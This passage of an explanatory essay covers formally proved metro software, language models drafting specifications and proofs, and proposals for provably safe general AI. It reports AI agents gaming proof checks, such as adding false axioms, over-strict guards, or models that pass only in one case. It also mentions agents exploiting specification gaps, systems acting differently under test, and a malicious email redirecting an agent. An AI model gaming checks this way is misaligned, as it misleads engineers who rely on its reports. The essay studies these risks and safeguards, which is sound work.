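Every arrangement described here gains safety by stopping the train when in doubt. In Gleirscher and colleagues' complete design, all three pairs of programs must report that the track is clear, so any one of the six programs can stop the train. If each program independently raised a false alarm once every 600 hours, a train would stop needlessly about once every 100 hours. A fleet of 1,000 trains, each running 20 hours a day, would have about 200 such stops a day.

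The controller can avoid some of these by waiting for the next image. Suppose it verified 300 metres of free track a moment ago and now receives a bad path. The train can continue as long as it could still stop within the rest of that distance. At 25 km/h, this gives the network more than half a minute to recover, but at 100 km/h the train would need more than 300 metres to stop. Waiting is also safe only if nobody steps onto the track in the meantime, so engineers would have to keep the wait much shorter than half a minute near stations and crossings.

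The greater difficulty is that stopping may itself be dangerous. Jackson and colleagues concede that their method becomes more problematic when interventions carry risks, since a bug in the main program is enough to trigger one. One such case is the French authority's example of smoke beside the track, where the train should speed up. Stopping may cause harm if the train is in a tunnel near a fire, or if it stands so long on an open line that passengers climb out beside a track in use.

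Engineers can handle many of these cases with ordinary rules, such as not letting a train enter a tunnel until the whole tunnel is clear, or having it continue at walking pace instead of stopping. But a proof that holds whatever the network outputs requires the controller to have at least one safe response in every situation. In a smoke-filled tunnel with a possible obstacle ahead, neither stopping nor continuing is sure to be safe. The choice then depends on whether the obstacle is real, so the safety case again needs a measured failure rate for the network.

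## Language models as writers of specifications, code and proofs

A neural network can also help build a train's software without running on the train. A language model, which is a network trained to produce text, can draft a specification, a program or a proof for developers to accept or reject. They can always reject a draft, whereas a train can't always stop safely, so the danger is that they accept a bad one.

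### Why a proof doesn't depend on its author

A formal proof is a series of steps, and a checker accepts it only if each step follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule, regardless of who wrote it. Siemens and CLEARSY already relied on this when they used refinement tools that nobody had proved correct. A language model can also do the refinement, provided its output is checked in the same way, and it can write the interactive proofs too.

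This argument requires a checker that never accepts a false statement. Bergeron and Trélat (2026) give two examples in *BARReL* of Atelier B's interactive prover accepting one. In the first, they entered the claim that some integer is not an integer and gave the minimum of the empty set as an example. The prover accepted the claim without checking that this minimum exists, which it does not.

The second example uses a rule from the database supplied with the prover. According to this rule, if a set *a* is neither a subset of *X* nor equal to *y*, then *a* has a member that is outside *X* and different from *y*. The rule fails when *y* is the empty set, *a* is the set whose only member is the empty set, and *X* is the set of all non-empty sets of integers. The condition is then true, but the conclusion is false because the only member of *a* is *y*.

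A program that tries thousands of commands and keeps whatever the prover accepts is more likely to find a loophole in the prover than an engineer guiding a proof about trains, who is unlikely to try the minimum of an empty set. Machine-written proofs therefore need a stricter checker.

BARReL provides one by translating Atelier B's obligations into Lean, a proof assistant in which a small program, the kernel, checks every step. In Lean, anyone who uses a minimum must first prove that it exists. Any rule that engineers add also needs a checked proof, whereas the train-protection program with 3,000 added rules relied on people to review about 450 of them. Engineers would still have to trust the kernel, the translation and the tool that generates the obligations, and they would have to learn Lean. In Bergeron and Trélat's test, Atelier B's own automation also left fewer proofs for people to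 do.

Event-B proofs may also get a second check. *Encoding Event-B Proof Rules in Prolog* (2026) describes a new prover inside ProB that can export its proofs to Rodin, the usual Event-B tool, which then replays them.

### What large proofs cost in 2026

Language models now write proofs far larger than those for any metro. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of Claude agents, language models that work step by step with software tools, wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, with occasional directions from one researcher. The proof uses 29,500 intermediate theorems, slightly more than Météor's 27,800 obligations, and many of the theorems must be much harder to prove.

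Two months later, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) reported that 1,000 agents running a newer model had reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours. Their proof was one-seventh as long, and they generated about 2 billion tokens (short pieces of text), compared with 6 billion the first time. At an assumed $25 per million tokens, this output would cost $50,000, not counting the text the models read. These agents had a head start, because the researchers gave them 60 statements to prove, the necessary definitions, and 47 lemmas from the first proof.

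The company Axiom Math took on a longer proof, the classification of finite simple groups, which fills about 15,000 published pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that its staff directed dozens of agents that produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. As at Roissy, writing everything down formally also tested the documents. It exposed many small mistakes in the published arguments and 34 more serious deviations that the team had to resolve. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports that the team had to prove one theorem by a different route from the published argument.

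Metro proofs should be easier. Abrial assumed that an engineer could finish 15 of Météor's interactive proofs in a day, so few of them can be hard. But no one seems to have published a test of a current language model on a real metro's proof obligations.

Unlike railway engineers, the mathematicians also had a short, agreed formal statement to prove. Fermat's theorem fits on one line, and a formal statement of it was already in Lean's mathematical library. Anthropic used a comparison program to confirm that Claude had proved exactly this statement, and the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. Roissy's abstract model had about 39,000 lines, and nobody had an agreed formal version to compare it with.

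### Added axioms and weak specifications

The tests closest to metro work use Event-B. *Event-B Agent* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that reads written requirements, drafts a model in several refinement steps, runs ProB and automatic provers on it, and repairs whatever fails. On 27 systems with 3 to 24 requirements each, the tool took an average of 74 minutes per system and proved 97.86% of the obligations, leaving about four unproved per system. It used the August 2025 version of GPT-5, so newer language models would probably leave fewer.

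The 97.86% measures how much of its own model the agent could prove, not how well that model matched the requirements. When the task was to find the smallest value in a list, a competing tool, PAT-Agent, produced a model that passed its checks but worked only if the smallest value was 3.

When a proof fails, Wang and colleagues' agent may change the model as well as the proof. For example, it can add an axiom or strengthen a guard (the condition under which an event may happen). Such changes are often correct, but they can also make a proof succeed for the wrong reason.

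In the Octys example, a train could disappear between two track sections if detection took 5 seconds, because the train travels its own length in 3.75 seconds. An agent could turn the failed proof into a valid one by adding the false axiom that every train takes at least 5 seconds to travel its own length.

A strengthened guard can hide a danger in a similar way. Suppose every train in a forbidden zone must have its emergency brake on, and the formal model contains an event in which a train enters the zone. If the agent adds a guard that allows this event only when the brake is already on, the requirement becomes easy to prove, but real trains can still enter the zone with the brake off.

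ProB can detect axioms that contradict each other, but the false axiom about train lengths contradicts nothing in the model. Another common check tests whether at least one event is possible in every reachable state. It catches guards so strict that the whole model stops, but misses the guard in the example, because other trains can still move. *Formal Model Construction Guided by Model-Based Proof Sketches* (2026) adds that a failed check gives little indication of which guard to repair.

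A simple protection is to let the agent change proofs freely but require it to send every new axiom or guard to an engineer. New axioms then go into the book of assumptions, where somebody has to confirm them. The agent must also not be able to change the statements it has to prove or the program that checks its proofs.

Weak specifications are harder to control. In the Roissy example with the missing "down" table, the proof succeeded because the developer had made the same mistake in the program and in the property. If one language model writes both from the same sentence, it may well misread the sentence the same way twice.

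### Claude's draft rules at CLEARSY

*Pragmatic Uses of AI in Formal Methods-Based Railway Projects* (Lecomte, Almeida and Maury, 2026) presents CLEARSY's early experience with AI. According to Lecomte and Germain, the uses include drafting specifications, helping with B proofs and turning relay circuit diagrams into logic.

Lecomte and Germain's own project, reported in July 2026, uses Claude to draft rules for checking ETCS track data. These data describe, among other things, the balises, beacons between the rails that send information to passing trains. Claude helped to compile a catalogue of 147 rules from four European specifications. Only the rules about track geometry are in scope:

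| Subject | Rules | Can the project check them? |
|---|---|---|
| Track geometry | 43 | Yes |
| Content of balise messages | 45 | No, this needs full decoding of the messages |
| Behaviour of the onboard computer | 30 | No, this needs a simulation of the computer |
| Operating procedures | 19 | No, the track data don't contain them |
| Encoding of messages | 10 | No, other equipment and tests cover this |

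CLEARSY had formalised 22 of the 43 rules. Another 60 rules express its own engineering conventions and data consistency checks, bringing the total to 82. Claude drafts each rule in B's mathematical language, CLEARSY's Data Solver applies it to the data, and an engineer reviews it. CLEARSY already required a second person to review each rule when people wrote them all.

One rule requires balises in the same group to be at least 5 metres apart. The solver multiplies distances by 100, so the rule has to use 500. A rule that used 5 would accept two balises 6 centimetres apart. Some early drafts contained unscaled values. Claude also confused positions measured along one piece of track with positions measured along the whole line.

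CLEARSY tried the first 42 rules on a dataset with planted errors. Seven rules reported violations, all of which matched planted errors. Another seven had nothing to check, for instance because the data contained no equipment of the type the rule covers. The remaining 28 reported no violations, which is weak evidence that they work, since a rule that is always true would also report none. Planting at least one violation of each rule would be a better test.

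In another case, Claude wrote a well-formed file for a simulator scenario, but the simulator rejected it because it lacked two fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from the data. Lecomte and Germain present this as the main example of their safeguards working, but it doesn't show that the safeguards would catch a wrong speed.

The project is still at an early stage. CLEARSY had checked only one of the simulator's regular databases, a small one, against just three rules, and found no violations. It has not yet published how many of Claude's drafts the reviewers rejected or how long the reviews took.

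### The work that remains if proof is free

The metro projects' labour figures indicate roughly how much labour language models could save. The table assumes that refinement and proof take no time and everything else takes as long as before. For Roissy, this removes the whole concrete model (24% of the work) and the proof of the abstract model (16%). For the Flushing line, it removes all the modelling and proving in B.

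| Project | Work remaining | Largest remaining item |
|---|---|---|
| Roissy | 60% | Abstract model apart from its proof, 39 of the 60 percentage points: 18 for questions and document analysis, about 16 for writing the model and 5 for inspections |
| Canarsie | 67% | Formalising requirements, 28 of 37 person-months |
| Flushing | 67% | Finding the safety argument and writing it in ordinary language, three-quarters of the remainder |

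Even if proof took no effort, about two-thirds of the work would therefore remain. On Canarsie, the saving would be 18 person-months, a tiny part of the cost of a metro project. The share saved would be smaller than the table suggests, because the figures leave out the failure studies and the safety team, among other things.

Language models could have a larger effect on what engineers choose to prove. Smaller railways might be able to afford system-level proofs like the one for the Flushing line, and engineers could redo every proof after each change. Demand may also grow because, according to Lecomte and Germain, EN 50716 highly recommends formal methods at all four safety integrity levels, whereas the previous standard did so only at the top two.

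If a language model also wrote the abstract model, Roissy's remaining work would fall by about another 16 percentage points, from 60% to about 44%. People would still have to do the 18 points of questions and document analysis. The inspections, originally 5 points, would probably take longer because reviewers could no longer ask the author what a formula was supposed to mean. If the inspections took three times as long, most of the extra saving would disappear.

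At Roissy, writing the formal model also exposed problems in the requirements. A language model may fill a gap in the requirements with a plausible guess where a developer would have had to ask a question. Ter Beek and colleagues warn that language models tend to answer even when uncertain, and that people tend to trust answers that read well. Developers can ask the model to list every ambiguity in the requirements, but can't be sure the list is complete.

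### Whether a rule means what the document means

A language model can also review a formal rule by comparing it with the English sentence it formalizes. This is a useful extra check, but its reliability has to be measured, because no proof can show that a formula matches an English sentence.

To show with 95% confidence that a model misreads fewer than one rule in 1,000, reviewers would have to check about 3,000 independent rules and find no mistakes, under the formula for failure-free tests. CLEARSY has 82 rules, so even if all of Claude's drafts had been correct, reviewers could conclude only that its error rate was below about 4%.

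Engineers can get a larger sample by changing one condition in each of many correct rules and counting how many of the changes the model detects. This would work well for slips such as writing 5 instead of 500, but less well for misunderstandings that the engineers share.

Cheap language models also make it practical to translate every requirement twice and have a prover compare the results, but the comparison misses any misreading that both translations share. If each translation misread one requirement in 100 and half of those misreadings were shared, the comparison would miss about five errors in a document with 1,000 requirements. Two runs of the same model are especially likely to share misreadings, so it would be better to compare a model's translation with one by an engineer who hasn't seen it.

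The final decision should therefore stay with somebody who knows the railway, though tools can make it easier. For example, a solver could produce a track layout that only just satisfies the rule. A signalling engineer would notice two balises drawn 6 centimetres apart much faster than a missing factor of 100 in a formula.

### Qualifying tools that a language model helped to write

Railway standards classify development tools by the harm a faulty tool could do. A T2 tool tests or checks the product, so a fault in it can hide an error but can't introduce one. CLEARSY's Data Solver is certified as a T2 tool. A T3 tool produces something that ends up in the product, such as code. A language model that wrote vital code would belong in T3 if the code weren't checked further, and using it that way would be hard to justify because its developers can't explain why it produces one line rather than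 another.

Ter Beek and colleagues keep the language model outside the safety argument by having established tools check everything it produces. Nobody has to certify the model itself, and the supplier who signs the safety case remains responsible. This works well for proofs, which a trusted checker can examine completely, but less well for rules, because the solver can't determine whether the rule it applies is the right one. For rules, the safety case depends on human review, so Lecomte and Germain specify who reviews each kind of draft, against which document, and what leads to rejection. They also propose logging each of the model's proposals with the result of the tools' checks.

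Confidentiality may add to the reviewers' work. CLEARSY used Claude only with public specifications and its own demonstration data, but for customers' projects it would have to run a model on private computers. Lecomte and Germain expect such models to be weaker. The solver and the reviewers would check a weaker model's drafts in the same way but would have to reject more of them, and CLEARSY doesn't yet know how much extra work this would cause.

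The programs around the solver also need checking. CLEARSY used Claude Code to help write the converter that turns the simulator's database into the solver's input, and the converter is not certified. If it left out a balise, the solver would never compare that balise with its neighbours and could report that all the distances were correct. Siemens dealt with a similar risk by using two independently written translators from B to Ada. CLEARSY could also use two independently written converters, provided the same language model doesn't write both.

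## Proposals to prove general AI systems safe

The metros' proofs cover software that does one job on one kind of railway. Some AI researchers want comparable guarantees for general AI systems, which can write programs, operate computers and advise people on almost any subject. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that AI systems capable of as much damage as aircraft or nuclear power plants should meet safety standards at least as strict. They add that tests alone would not be enough, partly because a system might recognise a test and behave differently during it.

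One argument for these proposals is an analogy with bridges. About 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for theory, but a weaker one for proof, since nobody proved that the later bridges couldn't fall.

### World model, specification and verifier

The approach that Dalrymple and colleagues call "guaranteed safe AI" has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier shows that the system meets the specification in the world the model describes. The verifier may give a proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure. As with the metros' basic machines, it doesn't matter how the AI system works inside.

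For each part, Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible methods by how much safety they would provide. They don't rate metros, but the metros' methods fit roughly as follows:

| Part | Highest level | Metro counterpart | Approximate level of the counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 5: the specification holds in every possible world | The Flushing line's model of trains, signals and drivers | 3 |
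| Safety specification | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts | A few handwritten properties, such as no overlap between protection zones | 3 |
| Verifier | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check | A proof checked by machine | 9 |

The metro projects achieved nearly the strongest kind of proof, but for a modest specification. A general AI system needs a much more ambitious specification and a world model that covers far more than a list of blocks and switches.

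People can't write such a model entirely by hand, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write parts of it as programs, or that a system could learn it from data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn to predict their environment while building a simpler, symbolic version that a verifier can analyse. A learned model may be wrong about situations missing from its data, so a proof based on it has the same weakness as a proof about computer-generated camera images.

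### Tegmark and Omohundro's guardrails

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) go further in *Provably safe systems*, calling proof the only path that guarantees safe, controlled artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-like or greater abilities. In outline, they argue that an AGI's calculations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions. They also argue that engineers can model physical, digital and social systems precisely and define "guardrails" that limit which actions can occur. In their view, people can then require even an AGI that nobody understands to prove that each action it recommends respects the guardrails, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

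The last step is sound and has become more practical now that language models write large proofs. The step that requires a precise model of social systems is doubtful. The claim that this is the only path is also partly a matter of definition, because it assumes that only a proof counts as a guarantee. Passengers' confidence in driverless metros rests on platform doors, brakes and tests as well as proof.

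### No two trains in one block, no serious harm

Consider a line with fixed blocks, where *blocks*(*t*) is the set of blocks that train *t* occupies. The rule that no two trains may share a block is:

∀t, u · t ∈ trains ∧ u ∈ trains ∧ t ≠ u ⇒ blocks(t) ∩ blocks(u) = ∅

Suppose a train may enter block *b* only if no other train occupies it. Entering adds *b* to the set of blocks that train occupies, and *b* is in no other train's set, so the sets still don't overlap. Leaving a block only makes a set smaller. Therefore, if no two trains share a block when service starts, no two will share one after any number of moves. The proof assumes that the detectors work and that trains stop where they should, and engineers can check both assumptions on the railway.

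Now suppose a company uses a software agent to buy supplies. The agent can read email, send messages and run database commands. A specification that it causes no serious harm might look like this:

∀w, a, w′ · a ∈ outputs ∧ leads(w, a, w′) ⇒ ¬serious_harm(w, a, w′)

In words, if the world is in state *w*, the agent produces output *a*, and the world ends up in state *w′*, then no serious harm has resulted from the output. The formula looks as precise as the first one, but most of its symbols lack definitions:

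| What needs a definition | Trains | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Enter or leave a block | Any text or command up to a maximum length |
| State | The blocks each train occupies | Every computer and person that the agent might affect |
| Consequences | A set gains or loses one block | Depend on unknown software faults and human decisions |
| Forbidden result | Two sets share a block | No agreed definition |

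Only the actions are easy to define. The consequences are hard to define even when only software is involved. A commenter on Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* gives the example of an agent whose ordinary requests might trigger an unknown bug in an old MySQL database server somewhere on the internet. To rule this out, the world model would need the code of every server that the agent might reach.

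People are harder to model than servers. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the verifier to check all of them, so that nobody has to predict which one will occur. But if the set includes everything a person could do, it includes responding to any message by hurting someone, so only an agent that never sends a message would pass. If engineers exclude some behaviours, they need evidence that people won't behave that way. Metro engineers also have to choose which behaviours to include in a sensor's contract, but they can test the sensor.

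Harm is also hard to define. If the purchasing agent cancels an order and the supplier dismisses a worker, whether the agent has caused serious harm depends partly on what would have happened otherwise. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026) gives the example of limiting the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. This might work for the purchasing agent. But if an agent balances a power grid, doing nothing could cause a blackout, so the comparison would permit actions almost as bad.

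Engineers could replace "serious harm" with something precise, such as "deleting records", but the agent could then satisfy the specification while overwriting every record with blanks. Unlike metro software, an agent pursuing a goal may search out gaps in its specification, which is why Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a specification for a capable system may have to be extremely accurate.

The second attempt therefore fails before any proof begins, because nobody can adequately define *leads* and *serious_harm*. A better prover wouldn't help.

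### Dickson's objections and the replies

Dickson (2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that certain internal faults wouldn't make the lander's software fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. According to one analysis he cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure on Mars missions.

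He also doubts that anyone could prove a DNA sequence harmless, because he thinks this would require simulating years of its effects on a human body. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need data about the body. Google's 2024 map of about a millionth of a human brain takes up 1.4 petabytes, so a map of a whole brain at the same level of detail would take up about 1.4 million petabytes. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds similarly says that such proposals would require something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

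One commenter objected that Dickson had attacked the wrong proposal, because Dalrymple and colleagues also mention DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. This narrower proposal is much easier to carry out, since it requires a list of forbidden sequences and a proof that the machine refuses them, not a simulated body. The objection is fair, but the proof wouldn't cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list, and Dickson quotes a passage in which Dalrymple and colleagues do aim to limit the risk from harmful uses in general.

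In reply to Dickson, Omohundro argued that engineers don't have to verify every possible program, because they can design systems to be verifiable. The metros support this argument, since their designers left out interrupts and floating-point arithmetic to make the systems verifiable. Omohundro also argued that physicists already know the laws behind all everyday phenomena. Another commenter answered that engineers use separate approximations for optical fibres, fluids and semiconductors, and that nobody has derived how water freezes from basic physics alone. This objection matters more for a proof than whether the basic laws are complete, because a proof needs a known limit on the error of every approximation it uses.

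Dalrymple and colleagues answer doubts about the world model with probability. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most *ε* at each step, a system proved safe in the model is safe in the real world for *n* steps with a probability of at least:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If *ε* is one in a million, this gives 99.9% for 1,000 steps but 37% for a million. An agent that takes one step per second would need an *ε* below 3 × 10⁻¹³ to meet Dollé's SIL 4 figure of one failure in a billion hours. Confirming that by testing would take about 3 billion error-free hours, the same as for an obstacle detector. A million copies of the agent could accumulate those hours in about four months, which trains can't do. But copies of one agent tend to make the same mistakes, and the harm from a message may appear only years later.

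They also argue that accurate world models must be possible, because an AI system would need one to carry out dangerous plans reliably. This doesn't quite follow, because a system planning an attack needs to predict only one route that works, while a safety proof has to cover every route. The system's world model may also be in a form that people can't inspect.

Their best reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least requires people to write them down. The Flushing line's books of assumptions show how useful this can be. However, the benefit depends on someone being able to check each assumption. A track engineer can measure a slope, but no specialist can confirm how everyone who receives an agent's messages will react.

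### What faster proofs change

In his reply, Omohundro reported that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. They were right, as the computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows. Dickson had predicted in his essay that AI advances would not greatly improve the models used in verification until it was too late. The new proofs don't disprove his prediction, because the mathematicians already had an exact statement to prove.

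Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest using AI to propose and criticise specifications, and to find cases in which two candidate specifications give different answers. For the purchasing agent, AI might reveal that a rule against deleting records permits overwriting them. People would still have to decide which answer is right, and Dalrymple and colleagues want public deliberation, where possible, to determine which risks are acceptable.

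A later objection comes from complexity theory. In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young reports a proof that even simplified versions of the problem of a system checking the meaning of its own output are NP-complete. This objection is limited on its own, because verifying ReLU networks is also NP-complete, and tools still settle many useful cases.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

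The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) allocated £59 million to these ideas through a programme called Safeguarded AI, which runs from mid-2024 to late 2027. Dalrymple was its first director. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper" that would let powerful AI act in critical fields only with mathematical guarantees. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists energy networks and clinical trials among the intended applications. By April 2025, nine teams were working on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

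The programme has since changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says it cancelled an £18 million plan to develop specialised AI because he expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary abilities soon anyway. The money went into tools for modelling and proof. ARIA also dropped the second phase of its applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

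ARIA's programme has moved towards systems that are easier to specify. Its main aim now is to have AI agents verify software and hardware, with machines checking the agents' proofs. ARIA doesn't say it made the change because modelling the physical world proved too hard, so the change is not direct evidence for Dickson's view. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes the toolkit as still being built and tested. One of the earlier teams has built mathematical models of pharmaceutical supply chains. Eight new cybersecurity projects share £22 million.

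In its call for these projects, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), ARIA argues that the range of attacks made purely by sending data to a computer is limited and can, in principle, be fully described. This category excludes attacks that rely on deceived employees, wrongly configured systems or tampering with suppliers, among other things. ARIA estimates that purely digital attacks account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks. The boundary has the same purpose as the metros' closed track, but more of the danger lies outside it. ARIA also acknowledges that specifications may be incomplete, so it plans for an independent team to attack each verified system for one week in every eight.

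Reducing the labor that proof requires could make a large difference here. ARIA estimates that verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. At 1,700 hours a year, that is about 5 hours a line, compared with 13 for SACEM.

### Agent tasks that resemble the metro

Writing code to an exact specification is the closest match. In November 2026 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code agents proved that the messaging app Signal's core encryption code has the security properties the team had specified, as reported in Newzroom dot Africa's *AI agents produced machine-checked proofs that Signal's encryption code meets its security* (2026). Translating a program into another language can be similar, because the original program is the specification. In both tasks a machine can check the agent's work before anyone uses it.

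Limiting an agent's access is another good match. One of ARIA's suggested projects is a program that runs AI agents and gives each one unforgeable tokens for the files, tools and network addresses it may use. The property to prove is short:

∀x, r · uses(x, r) ⇒ r ∈ tokens(x)

An agent can use a resource only if it holds that resource's token. Agents can pass on tokens they hold but can't create new ones. Suppose a purchasing agent has tokens for the catalogue and a folder of draft orders, and a malicious email causes it to try to send the customer list to a stranger. It has no token for the list or the stranger's address, so the program that checks tokens blocks access to both, whatever the agent's neural network outputs. Blocking access is also safe, like stopping a train, because the worst result is a late order.

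The proof doesn't cover how an agent uses the access it has. If the purchasing agent is allowed to email suppliers, it can send them fraudulent orders. Another suggested project is to prove that every message and command passes through a fixed series of checks before leaving the system. ARIA explicitly excludes the correctness of content filters from that proof, so engineers would still have to measure how often a filter lets a fraudulent order through.

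Dalrymple and colleagues' own examples differ in the same way. For code translation, the specification is that the two programs behave equivalently and that the new one lacks certain security flaws. For a household robot, it includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", which engineers would first have to define.
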